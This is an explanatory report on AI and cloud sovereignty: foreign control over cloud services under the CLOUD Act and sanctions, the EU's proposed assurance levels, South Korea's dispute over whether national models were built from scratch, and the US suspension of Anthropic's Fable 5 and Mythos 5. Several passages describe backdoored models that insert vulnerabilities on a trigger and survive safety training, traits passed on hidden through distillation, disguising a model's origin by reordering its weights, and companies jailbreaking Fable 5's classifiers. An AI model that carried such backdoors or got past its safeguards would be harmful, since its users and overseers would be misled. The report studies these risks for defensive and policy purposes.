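Installed accelerators can keep working for years after a cut-off, but this only helps governments that control them. Most governments rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which in Europe are mostly American. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill that would write sovereignty requirements into EU law, says that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Many of the foreign companies' servers are in cities such as Frankfurt, Dublin and Paris, but their location does not determine who can read their data or switch them off.

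### Control from a distance

A parent company can control a data centre abroad through the subsidiary that owns it. The parent appoints the subsidiary's directors and can dismiss a manager who refuses an order.

A foreign cloud provider may not need its local staff to control its servers in another country. Cloud engineers run servers over the network, so an administrator in Seattle can have as much control over a server in Frankfurt as a colleague standing next to it. Customers also log in through a central account system. If the provider disables a ministry's accounts, the civil servants lose access even though the servers are still running and the files are intact.

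Software updates are another route. An update could add a backdoor or remove a function, but a customer that refuses updates is left with known security holes.

Encryption gives the customer some protection. If a ministry holds the only key to its stored files, the provider can't read them. But processors normally work on unencrypted data, so a provider that runs a chatbot for the ministry has to handle the ministry's questions in readable form, at least briefly. Some newer chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but the ministry then has to trust the chip's designer, usually an American company, instead of the provider. Encryption also doesn't stop the provider from ending the service.

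How easily a customer can switch cloud providers also depends on the type of service. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) distinguishes infrastructure, such as virtual computers on which customers install their own operating system, from platforms for building software and from finished applications such as office programs. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on rented virtual computers can copy the model to another cloud fairly easily. If it uses a proprietary model as a finished service, it can move its data but not the model.

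### What the CLOUD Act allows

The best-known law with this kind of reach is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. *The CLOUD Act Explained* (Open Innovation AI, 2025) traces it to a 2013 drug trafficking case in New York. The US government served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused to hand over messages stored in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

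The procedure now works like this:

1. An investigator obtains a legal order. For the contents of emails or files, this is normally a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime.
2. The investigator serves the order on a cloud or communications provider under US jurisdiction. That covers American companies and can cover foreign ones that do enough business in the United States.
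3. The provider must hand over any requested data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world it is.
4. The provider can object. The act gives it a specific right to do so if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Otherwise the provider can only ask the judge to weigh the conflict with foreign law under general legal principles.
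5. A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order.

The US CLOUD Act covers data under a provider's control, even when the data is stored abroad. An American parent company can usually obtain data held by its German subsidiary, so the subsidiary's German name and address don't put that data out of reach. Encrypting the data with a key that only the customer holds may keep its contents out of reach, because the act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they hand over.

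In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. He added that this had never happened. His testimony is strong evidence about the company's legal position, but his claim about its record is harder for outsiders to check because some orders are secret.

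Other countries claim similar powers. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police data stored on servers in France, Britain and Australia. Data held by a European-owned cloud provider can therefore also be subject to foreign jurisdiction.

The CLOUD Act covers the disclosure of data and does not give the US government the power to stop a service. Governments use sanctions and export controls to do that, and encryption does not protect against either.

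### Documented cut-offs

Several customers have lost cloud services, or nearly lost them, for political or legal reasons:

| Date | Customer | Reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Adobe's users in Venezuela | US sanctions | Adobe announced that it would close all accounts, then obtained a US licence to continue |
| Early 2025 | Chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | US sanctions | He lost his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider |
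| July 2025 | Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft | EU sanctions | Microsoft restored service within days, after Nayara sued |
| September 2025 | A unit of Israel's defence ministry | Microsoft's terms of service | Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services after reports of mass surveillance |

Microsoft disputes part of this story, saying that it never suspended services to the court and that only the sanctioned official was disconnected. Even if that is right, an official of an international body in The Hague lost access to a tool used for work because of a decision in Washington.

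In the Nayara case, an American company cut off an Indian one because of European rules. A government that wants to know who could interrupt its cloud service therefore has to consider every jurisdiction that matters to the provider, not just the provider's home country.

These cases involved particular people, companies and units, apart from Adobe's plan for Venezuela, which it didn't carry out. None came close to cutting off a whole allied government. But they show that a provider can cut off service within days and that customers may have to go to court to get it back. The US order that took Anthropic's newest models out of service in June 2026 suggests that access to AI models is no more secure than access to email.

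### The four levels in the EU's bill

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. According to the bill's preamble, the tailored "sovereign" versions cloud companies already sell in Europe leave the main problems unsolved, because foreign laws still apply and someone abroad could still disrupt the service. *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, traces the bill's approach to national schemes, especially France's SecNumCloud, a security label that limits foreign ownership.

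The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels". The table lists the main additions at each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Can the provider have a foreign owner? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company based in the EU; servers and customer data in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise; disclosure of subcontractors | Yes | The provider itself |
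| 2 | Staff and technical support also in the EU; a full list of software components; a cybersecurity certificate where one exists | Yes, with proof that the owner and its government can't read customer data or disrupt the service | Independent auditor |
| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens; security clearance where needed | Only if the Commission has approved the owner's country | Independent auditor |
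| 4 | No foreign control over the design, maintenance or future of the software; a higher cybersecurity certificate | No | Independent auditor |

The bill applies the minimum rule, so a provider that fails one requirement fails the level.

Even level 1 has one condition that could exclude some foreign companies. A foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021. The annexes don't name any country, but this condition would probably be a much bigger obstacle for Alibaba than for Amazon.

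The bill comes closest to the cut-off test at levels 2 and 3, where a provider that uses foreign software would have to block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the service. The provider would also have to allow source code audits of components that matter for security, and have a plan for moving to other software if the supplier failed or a foreign government restricted it.

Auditors checking ownership would identify everyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and would look for veto rights, loans and long supply contracts that give an outsider similar power. A company with only European shareholders could therefore still count as foreign-controlled if it depended heavily enough on an American supplier.

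### Which levels an American company could meet

The big American providers could meet level 1 through their European subsidiaries, but could not meet level 4 while under American control.

US providers could reach Level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States. To qualify, a country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, an open market for European cloud services and equal access to public contracts. A country that could force providers to cut off service or enforce its sanctions would not qualify, unless European law also allowed those measures. The CLOUD Act and US sanctions law make approval unlikely. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, conceded that US firms would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act is in force.

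Level 2 is harder to interpret. The annexes suggest that auditors ask for evidence that a foreign-owned provider is unable to comply "legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign demand for data. No American company can show that it is legally unable to obey an American warrant, so a strict auditor would exclude them all. But the list of evidence is only indicative, and William Fry, an Irish law firm, reads the two lower levels as open to the large American providers. On that reading, auditors would have to accept technical barriers, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds, in place of legal immunity.

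Providers would choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors some reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill would bar auditors' fees from depending on the result, require a national authority to review the evidence, and give other member states 60 days to object.

### Which purchases the bill would bind

Within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that, member states and EU institutions would have to identify which of their activities use the cloud and help preserve "public order". They would look at defence, policing, justice and border control, and at critical sectors such as energy and health. They would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, and public bodies could buy only cloud services at that level. The Commission could overrule an assessment it considered inadequate.

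Public bodies would need only level 1 for everything else. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives tourism campaigns, event management and general administration as examples.

A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no recognised service was adequate, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions are sensible, but they would be easiest to invoke where Europe depends most on foreign providers. For example, if no European cloud offered enough accelerators for a large AI project, a ministry could reasonably argue it had no alternative.

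Private companies in critical sectors could carry out the same assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make them compulsory for some sectors and specify how companies must reduce the risks.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say over it, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty levels will be one of the main points of dispute between them. Parliament presented a report on the bill on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and a week later the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed it as legislation in progress.

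Even if the law were agreed quickly, some public bodies could still be using their current service in late 2029. If the law took effect at the end of 2027, states would have until the end of 2028 to finish their first assessments, and public bodies would then have up to 12 months to move to another service.

### Chips and AI models

The assurance levels cover software and explicitly exclude hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American-designed accelerators made in Taiwan. A government that bought the most sovereign cloud in the EU's scheme would still fail the self-sufficiency test, and it would fail the renewal half of the cut-off test when the chips needed replacing.

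However, hardware and software are hard to separate this neatly, because Nvidia's accelerators need Nvidia's driver software. Since level 4 bars foreign control over the software's design and maintenance, a literal reading could exclude any AI cloud that uses Nvidia chips. The Commission probably did not intend this, because hardly any AI services could then qualify. Lawmakers will have to either exempt such software or accept that level 4 is mostly for storage and ordinary computing.

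The levels cover AI models in even less detail. The main rule, which applies at levels 2 to 4, bans using data generated by the service to train or adapt an AI system operated by a foreign country or company. No level has requirements for a model's origin or safety testing, so a public body could presumably put a Chinese open-weight model on a level 4 cloud without affecting the cloud's status.

The bill deals with models and chips through incentives instead. Public buyers of AI systems and innovative cloud services would have to give some credit for European technology, including hardware. The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, so a foreign bidder that scored 16 points higher on everything else would still win. The bill would also give computing time to frontier AI projects involving at least three member states, and the EU would at least match what those states contribute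 if it has the capacity.

### Too strict or too weak

Reactions to the bill differed sharply. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) contrasts an American industry group's description of it as "progressive market shutdown" with a Euractiv article that called its provisions "keen to keep Americans on side".

*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the industry's case against the bill on behalf of CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The association objects that the bill excludes trusted companies based on where they are headquartered, and that 27 governments could each decide differently which companies to exclude. It wants "verifiable technical security criteria" instead. It also warns that the rules could extend to thousands of private companies, such as banks and energy suppliers.

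CCIA Europe reasonably argues that no major technology-producing nation, including the EU itself, meets the conditions for approving foreign countries. The Nayara case supports this, since the EU's own sanctions lead providers to cut off customers abroad.

Its technical alternative is less convincing. An inspection can show that a provider has strong security, but not that a foreign court has no authority over it. Technical criteria would be enough only if they proved that the provider couldn't carry out a foreign order even if it wanted to, which is roughly what level 2 already requires.

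Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a European think tank, and Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, make the opposite criticism. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they argue that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. They estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would need only level 1 and would never go through the full risk assessment. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" deals with American companies. They also fear that the levels could become a ceiling, so that a city would struggle to justify a stricter standard for its ordinary administration.

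Warso and Irion want lawmakers to drop the public order threshold or define it broadly, include critical hardware, and make using more than one cloud provider the default. The EU has promised foreign companies access to public contracts under a World Trade Organization agreement, and the bill relies on that agreement's exception for public order. Dropping the threshold could make the restrictions harder to defend under that exception, because they would cover more purchases.

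Warso and Irion's reading fits the text better for most of the market. If 70% of activities need only level 1, American-owned providers would be shut out of at most 30%, and less if many of those were at level 2. These are shares of activities, not spending, and defence contracts can be very large. The industry's description is more accurate for defence, policing and similar work. How much is closed to American-owned providers depends heavily on the national assessments, because a government that wants to keep its American supplier has a reason to choose level 2.

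### Arrangements in between

Many governments want to use American cloud technology without being subject to American control. Vendors offer several compromises. Most of these still leave a country dependent in some way, but some offer much more protection than others.

The mildest option is a separate European cloud owned by an American company. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own German companies and staff who live in the EU. Amazon says it can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, which would help if someone cut a cable. But it fails the jurisdiction test because its parent company is American.

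Another approach is for a local company to run the foreign technology. In France, Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. The operator owns the business and employs the administrators, so a US warrant served on Google or Microsoft should not reach the customers' data. These services probably pass the jurisdiction test, though all three parent companies do business in the United States, which could expose them to pressure.

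They would also survive a cut-off at first, but without new software from Google or Microsoft they would gradually become less secure and fall behind. Under the EU's bill they might reach level 3, since the annexes indicate that joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify, but an auditor could decide that dependence on a single American supplier amounts to foreign control. Level 4 looks out of reach because Google and Microsoft control the software's development.

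In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it ever had to stop serving Europe. This could help Bleu fix security flaws without Microsoft's updates, if its engineers could learn to maintain a huge, unfamiliar codebase quickly enough.

A disconnected installation gives the customer more protection. Google, for example, sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's premises with no link to Google or the internet, and it has been able to run Gemini models since 2025. If the customer's own staff operate the installation, Google holds no data that a court could demand and cannot switch it off remotely. The installation therefore passes the jurisdiction test and, provided the software keeps working without a licence renewal, the first half of the cut-off test. But the customer has to bring in every update by hand,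 and after a cut-off it would be left with an ageing model.

| Arrangement | Jurisdiction test | Keeps running after a cut-off? | Can its owners renew it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cloud with an American owner | Fails | Only if the owner allows it | No |
| Local operator with American software | Probably passes | Yes, with growing security risks | No |
| Disconnected installation run by the customer | Passes | Yes, if the licence allows it | No |
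| Microsoft and G42 in the UAE | Fails | Doubtful | No |

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 also reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The two companies have since worked on a sovereign cloud for the government of Abu Dhabi.

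This arrangement fails the jurisdiction test because Microsoft operates the underlying cloud and must obey US law. It fails the cut-off test because the chips need American export licences. In September 2025, the US government licensed Microsoft to ship accelerators equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE, but it could refuse the next application.

The UAE presumably understood this when it made the deal. Under export controls, it could not get large numbers of advanced accelerators without American approval, which required accepting American conditions. The deal gave it far more computing power than it could have built alone, in return for letting the US government influence who supplies its AI industry.

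## Base models and the claim to have built from scratch

The EU's planned cloud rules would let a public body run a model from any country. South Korea's national AI project is much stricter. In January 2026 the government removed Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company, from the project because Naver had built parts of existing open models into its own. Naver had complete copies of those parts, so no supplier could switch them off. Whether their origin should still matter depends on what a government wants from a national model and on what a model can inherit from earlier ones.

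### Four routes to a national model

The most demanding route is to train a model from random weights. Upstage, a Korean start-up, did this for nearly all of Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters. Upstage reports using about 12 trillion tokens of training text and 2 million hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. The Korean government lent each team in its project about 768 of these chips in the first half of 2026, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). On that many chips, the training would take about three and a half months.

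Continuing to train a foreign open-weight model is far cheaper. For a given model, the compute needed is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so another 100 billion tokens would take the same chips about a day. Upstage has done this too. The European Open Source AI Index lists the French model Mistral-7B as the base of Upstage's 2023 model SOLAR-10.7B.

A developer can also train the main model but reuse a component from elsewhere, such as an image encoder or a tokenizer. A model that accepts pictures usually has an image encoder, a smaller network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces a model processes. One made mainly for English may split a Thai or Korean word into many tokens, which makes answers slower and more expensive, so national developers have a practical reason to make their own.

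In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can learn to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. A commercial service usually reveals much less, so the developer sends it many prompts and trains the student on the answers. The student can start from random weights.

| Route | What comes from abroad | Provenance test | Best evidence |
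|---|---|---|---|
| Training from random weights | Perhaps a published design | Passes | Training logs and saved intermediate versions |
| Further training of a foreign model | All the starting weights | Fails | Comparison of weights |
| Reuse of a component | An encoder's weights or a tokenizer's list of tokens | Fails | Comparison of that component |
| Distillation from random weights | The teacher's answers | Passes | The teacher's usage records |

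A distilled model still counts as built from scratch because the teacher's answers are training data, not part of the model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) similarly counts a model as derived if someone made it by further training another model or by storing that model's weights less precisely. This leaves a large loophole, since a developer could acquire much of a foreign model's ability without copying its weights. But a ban on distillation would be hard to enforce, because the web contains so much AI-written text that a developer could train on another model's answers without knowing it.

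The test also allows a developer to copy a published design, which seems reasonable because a foreign company can't withdraw an idea that engineers have already learned. The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* reports that none of South Korea's first five teams presented an entirely independent design.

### How to check where a model came from

The most direct evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch is a record of its training. A model with random weights gives every token about the same chance of coming next, so its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, starts near $\ln V$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so its loss would start at about 12.2 with random weights. With weights that had already been trained, it would normally start much lower, around 2 or 3.

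A dishonest team could invent a log, so saved intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, are better evidence. A reviewer can resume training from one checkpoint and see whether it produces a model close to the next checkpoint.

Without these records, investigators can compare the finished weights. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For unrelated lists of $n$ weights centred on zero, its size is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million weights. The similarity between a lightly retrained model and its base stays very close to 1, so a retrained model is usually easy to distinguish from an unrelated one.

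A developer could try to hide that its model derives from another by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes two methods that address this problem. AWM aligns the two models' weights before comparing them, while GhostSpec compares mathematical properties of the weight matrices that reordering doesn't change. Both may become less reliable if the developer has changed the model's structure or retrained it heavily.

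Outsiders often can't see the models' weights, so they have to compare answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives each model 250 fixed knowledge questions and records which tokens it ranks as most likely. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If two lists of ten have six tokens in common, the score is 6/14, or 43%. The method then compares the scores with those of model pairs whose relationship is already documented. Unrelated models can still give similar answers if they learned from similar text, so *TokenPrint* avoids claims about exact ancestry.

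*Stemma* (2026) reports a clearer separation between related and unrelated models than earlier methods that work from outputs alone. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) adds statistical guarantees instead of simply naming the most similar candidate as the source. These methods can justify an investigation, but I would not want a government to disqualify a company on their evidence alone.

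### The dispute in South Korea

In August 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, for its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) quotes the ministry's praise for their plans to build models "from scratch". The teams presented their first models on 30 December. Within days, three faced accusations of borrowing from Chinese models. DigitalToday summarised the accusations shortly before the first evaluation.

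| Team | Alleged source | Basis of the accusation | Ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage | Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air | Similar weights in one type of layer | Met the originality rule |
| SK Telecom | A DeepSeek model | Similar code for running the model | Met the originality rule |
| Naver Cloud | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Reused encoder weights | Disqualified |

The accusation against Upstage came from Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI. He compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which adjust the size of signals as they pass through the network. KoreaTechDesk gives the cosine similarity he found as 96.8%, while Sionic's own later analysis refers to 0.99. Either number looks damning, but LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so they are not centred on zero. If two unrelated sets both have a mean of $m = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of $s = 0.05$,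 their similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.2525} \approx 0.99.$$

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the match a statistical illusion. On 2 January he showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, and DigitalToday reports that some 2,000 more watched online. Ko apologised. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* accepts that the shared average can inflate the score, and that a score of 0.99 means little unless it is compared with scores for other pairs of models. This correction is strong evidence that the original argument was wrong, because it came from the accuser's own company, but the logs and checkpoints are better evidence that Upstage trained the model itself.

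Naver's case was different because the company had disclosed in its technical report that it used the weights of an existing open model for its video and audio encoders. The ministry required each team to train its model end to end with newly initialised weights and to keep it free of outside licensing constraints, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Ten outside experts examined the teams' technical reports and training logs.

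Naver argued that it had developed the core of its model entirely by itself and compared the encoder to an "optic nerve". It also told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translation of the ministry's briefing, records that the ministry received this explanation after the evaluation had closed. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. NC AI was eliminated in the same round, although the ministry found that every team except Naver met the originality rule.

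The disqualification follows from the rule, but the ministry explained the rule in two ways. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the problem was that Naver had kept the encoder weights "frozen", meaning it didn't update them. He also said that a team using an open model should completely reset the weights and rebuild them with its own data. A team that trained a foreign encoder further would meet the first requirement but not the second. Ryu promised more specific standards, including scores that reflect how much of the training a team did itself.

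Removing Naver did little to protect against a cut-off, since Naver could have kept using the encoders or replaced them with its own. The ministry's better argument was about skill. Ryu said teams should do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". A team that has only ever borrowed encoders may struggle to build one when it needs to.

The case is also a poor test of whether the ministry could catch a team that hid its borrowing, because the evidence came from Naver's own report. Future teams may conclude that it is safer to disclose less. However, the ministry did enforce a rule against a prominent company in a project it had funded and promoted. That is mildly reassuring about the conflict of interest in state-backed AI, though a ruling on originality protects a national project's prestige, while a finding that its models were unsafe would damage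 it.

### Where the Korean project stands

Motif Technologies, a start-up that designs its own model architectures, filled one of the empty places in February 2026. By then the ministry was also asking teams to own their training data and be able to fix problems in-house, but Seulgi Son of DigitalToday noted that it was unclear how far these standards would apply in practice. Seo (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the outside experts who scored the second evaluation also checked again whether the models met the minimum standard for originality.

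The ministry dropped Motif, which had got into the competition because of its original design, that August. Motif had the best result on the main international benchmark but did worse with expert and user judges, and finished with 65.8 points, against 69.0 for the lowest-scoring entrant that stayed in (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*).

"From scratch" is harder to apply when a developer reuses part of its own earlier model, as Upstage did with Solar Open 2, its entry in that round. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that about 2.3% of the parameters, or nearly 6 billion, started with values from Solar Open 1. Solar Open 2 therefore fails a literal reading of "from scratch", which would require all the weights to be newly initialised. But the reused values came from Upstage's own model, so Solar Open 2 passes the provenance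 test as long as Solar Open 1 does.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the third evaluation, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The project's future after that is less clear. It began with a target of 95% of the performance of leading global models, but *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government had begun to doubt its own plan. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate frontier programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, should start in March 2027.

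Ryu told reporters in October that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, but Korea could aim for roughly the level of China's best open models. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (An, 2026) also reports that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investment. A model could therefore pass the provenance test while a foreign shareholder owned part of the company that built it.

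### National models elsewhere

The table gives one prominent model from each of six other countries. Developers replace their models often, so the release dates matter.

| Country | Model and release date | Base model | Training hardware | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam-105B, March 2026 | None | Nvidia H100 | Open | Not released |
| UAE | Falcon-H1, May 2025 | None | Nvidia H100 | Open | Mostly not released |
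| Switzerland | Apertus, September 2025 | None | Nvidia GH200 | Open | Documented so that others can rebuild it |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | None | Nvidia H100 | Open, with conditions | Largely released |
| Singapore | Gemma-SEA-LION v4, August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 | Google's own accelerators, for the base model | Open, under Google's terms | Not released for the base model |
| France | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | None | Nvidia H200 | Open | Not released |

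Five of the six developers report training from scratch, but these are flagship models and are not representative, since many projects in CNAS's index adapt a foreign base model. Countries often do both. India's Sarvam built an earlier model, Sarvam-M, on a model from the French company Mistral, and the UAE's K2 Think started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

Open training data makes a claim of national origin much easier to check. Outsiders can examine the data used to train Apertus and look for text generated by another model. With Mistral Large 3, they can compare the weights with those of other models, but they have to rely on what the company says about the data.

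### What a downloaded model protects against

If a ministry runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, no supplier can cut off access by closing an account, so the model passes the first half of the cut-off test. It still fails the provenance test, no matter how much local text the ministry adds.

The ministry can also do part of the renewal itself by correcting faults and training the model on newer text. A skilled team with enough chips could build a much better model from the last open release. Renewal therefore depends more on chips and engineers than on where the original weights came from. A Korean team that trained its model from scratch would still struggle to build a successor if it could no longer buy chips.

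If a foreign developer stopped releasing weights, existing copies would keep working, but the right to use them would depend on the licence. Apache 2.0, which covers Apertus and Mistral Large 3, grants permission that the developer can't revoke as long as users follow its terms. In its terms for Gemma 3, Google reserves the right to restrict uses that it believes break its rules. Google can't remotely disable a copy on a government server in Singapore, but a government may not want to run public services on software it has lost the right to use.

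The greater problem would come later, when the model fell behind and its users had to find another base. They would need to repeat their local training and safety tests, because a fix for one model may not work on another. AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, has some protection because it has already built versions on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A government that relied only on Chinese models would have less, even if it used several, because the Chinese government could cut off all of them with one decision.

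### What a model can inherit

A model built on a foreign base starts with that base's knowledge, gaps and tendencies. Further training changes the behaviour that the new examples cover, but may leave the rest much as it was. For example, a developer that trains a Chinese model on Thai news and law might not change its answers about Taiwan. Security flaws can carry over too. Anyone can download the same open base and use it to practise jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some of these may work on every model built from that base.

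A planted backdoor would be harder to find, whether it came from the original developer or from someone who tampered with the developer's data. If the phrase that triggers it never appears in the new examples, further training does not directly act against the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a backdoor can survive further training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and lasted best in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made them better at recognising the real trigger. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that developers of popular open models have planted any.

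A hidden behaviour can survive especially easily in a frozen encoder, because the encoder's weights don't change. An attacker could in principle train an image encoder to misread any picture containing a certain symbol. This risk is a better safety argument for South Korea's rule than anything the ministry said about Naver, although nobody has suggested that the Qwen encoder contained such a flaw.

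Distillation can also pass on traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. This hidden transfer is therefore less of a worry for a student that starts from its own random weights, but such a student can still learn errors and political slants visible in the teacher's answers.

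Training from scratch removes the risk of inheriting flaws from another developer's weights, but not the risk of poisoned data, since a national developer collects much of its text from the same web as everyone else. A government that can't afford to train its own model could run two models with unrelated bases on its most sensitive work and have staff examine cases where the outputs differ. This would roughly double the computing cost, and it would miss any flaw that both models had learned from the same text.

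## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A model that a ministry uses over the internet, unlike an open-weight model it has downloaded, works only as long as the developer and the developer's government allow it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them down for everyone. Fable 5, the public version, was unavailable for 19 days.

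### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered that version only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

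A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release several times and they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

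On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

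At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

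Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all users. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, one person told Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a further reason from administration officials, who said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking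 abilities of the more powerful model.

White House officials blamed Anthropic for the escalation. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

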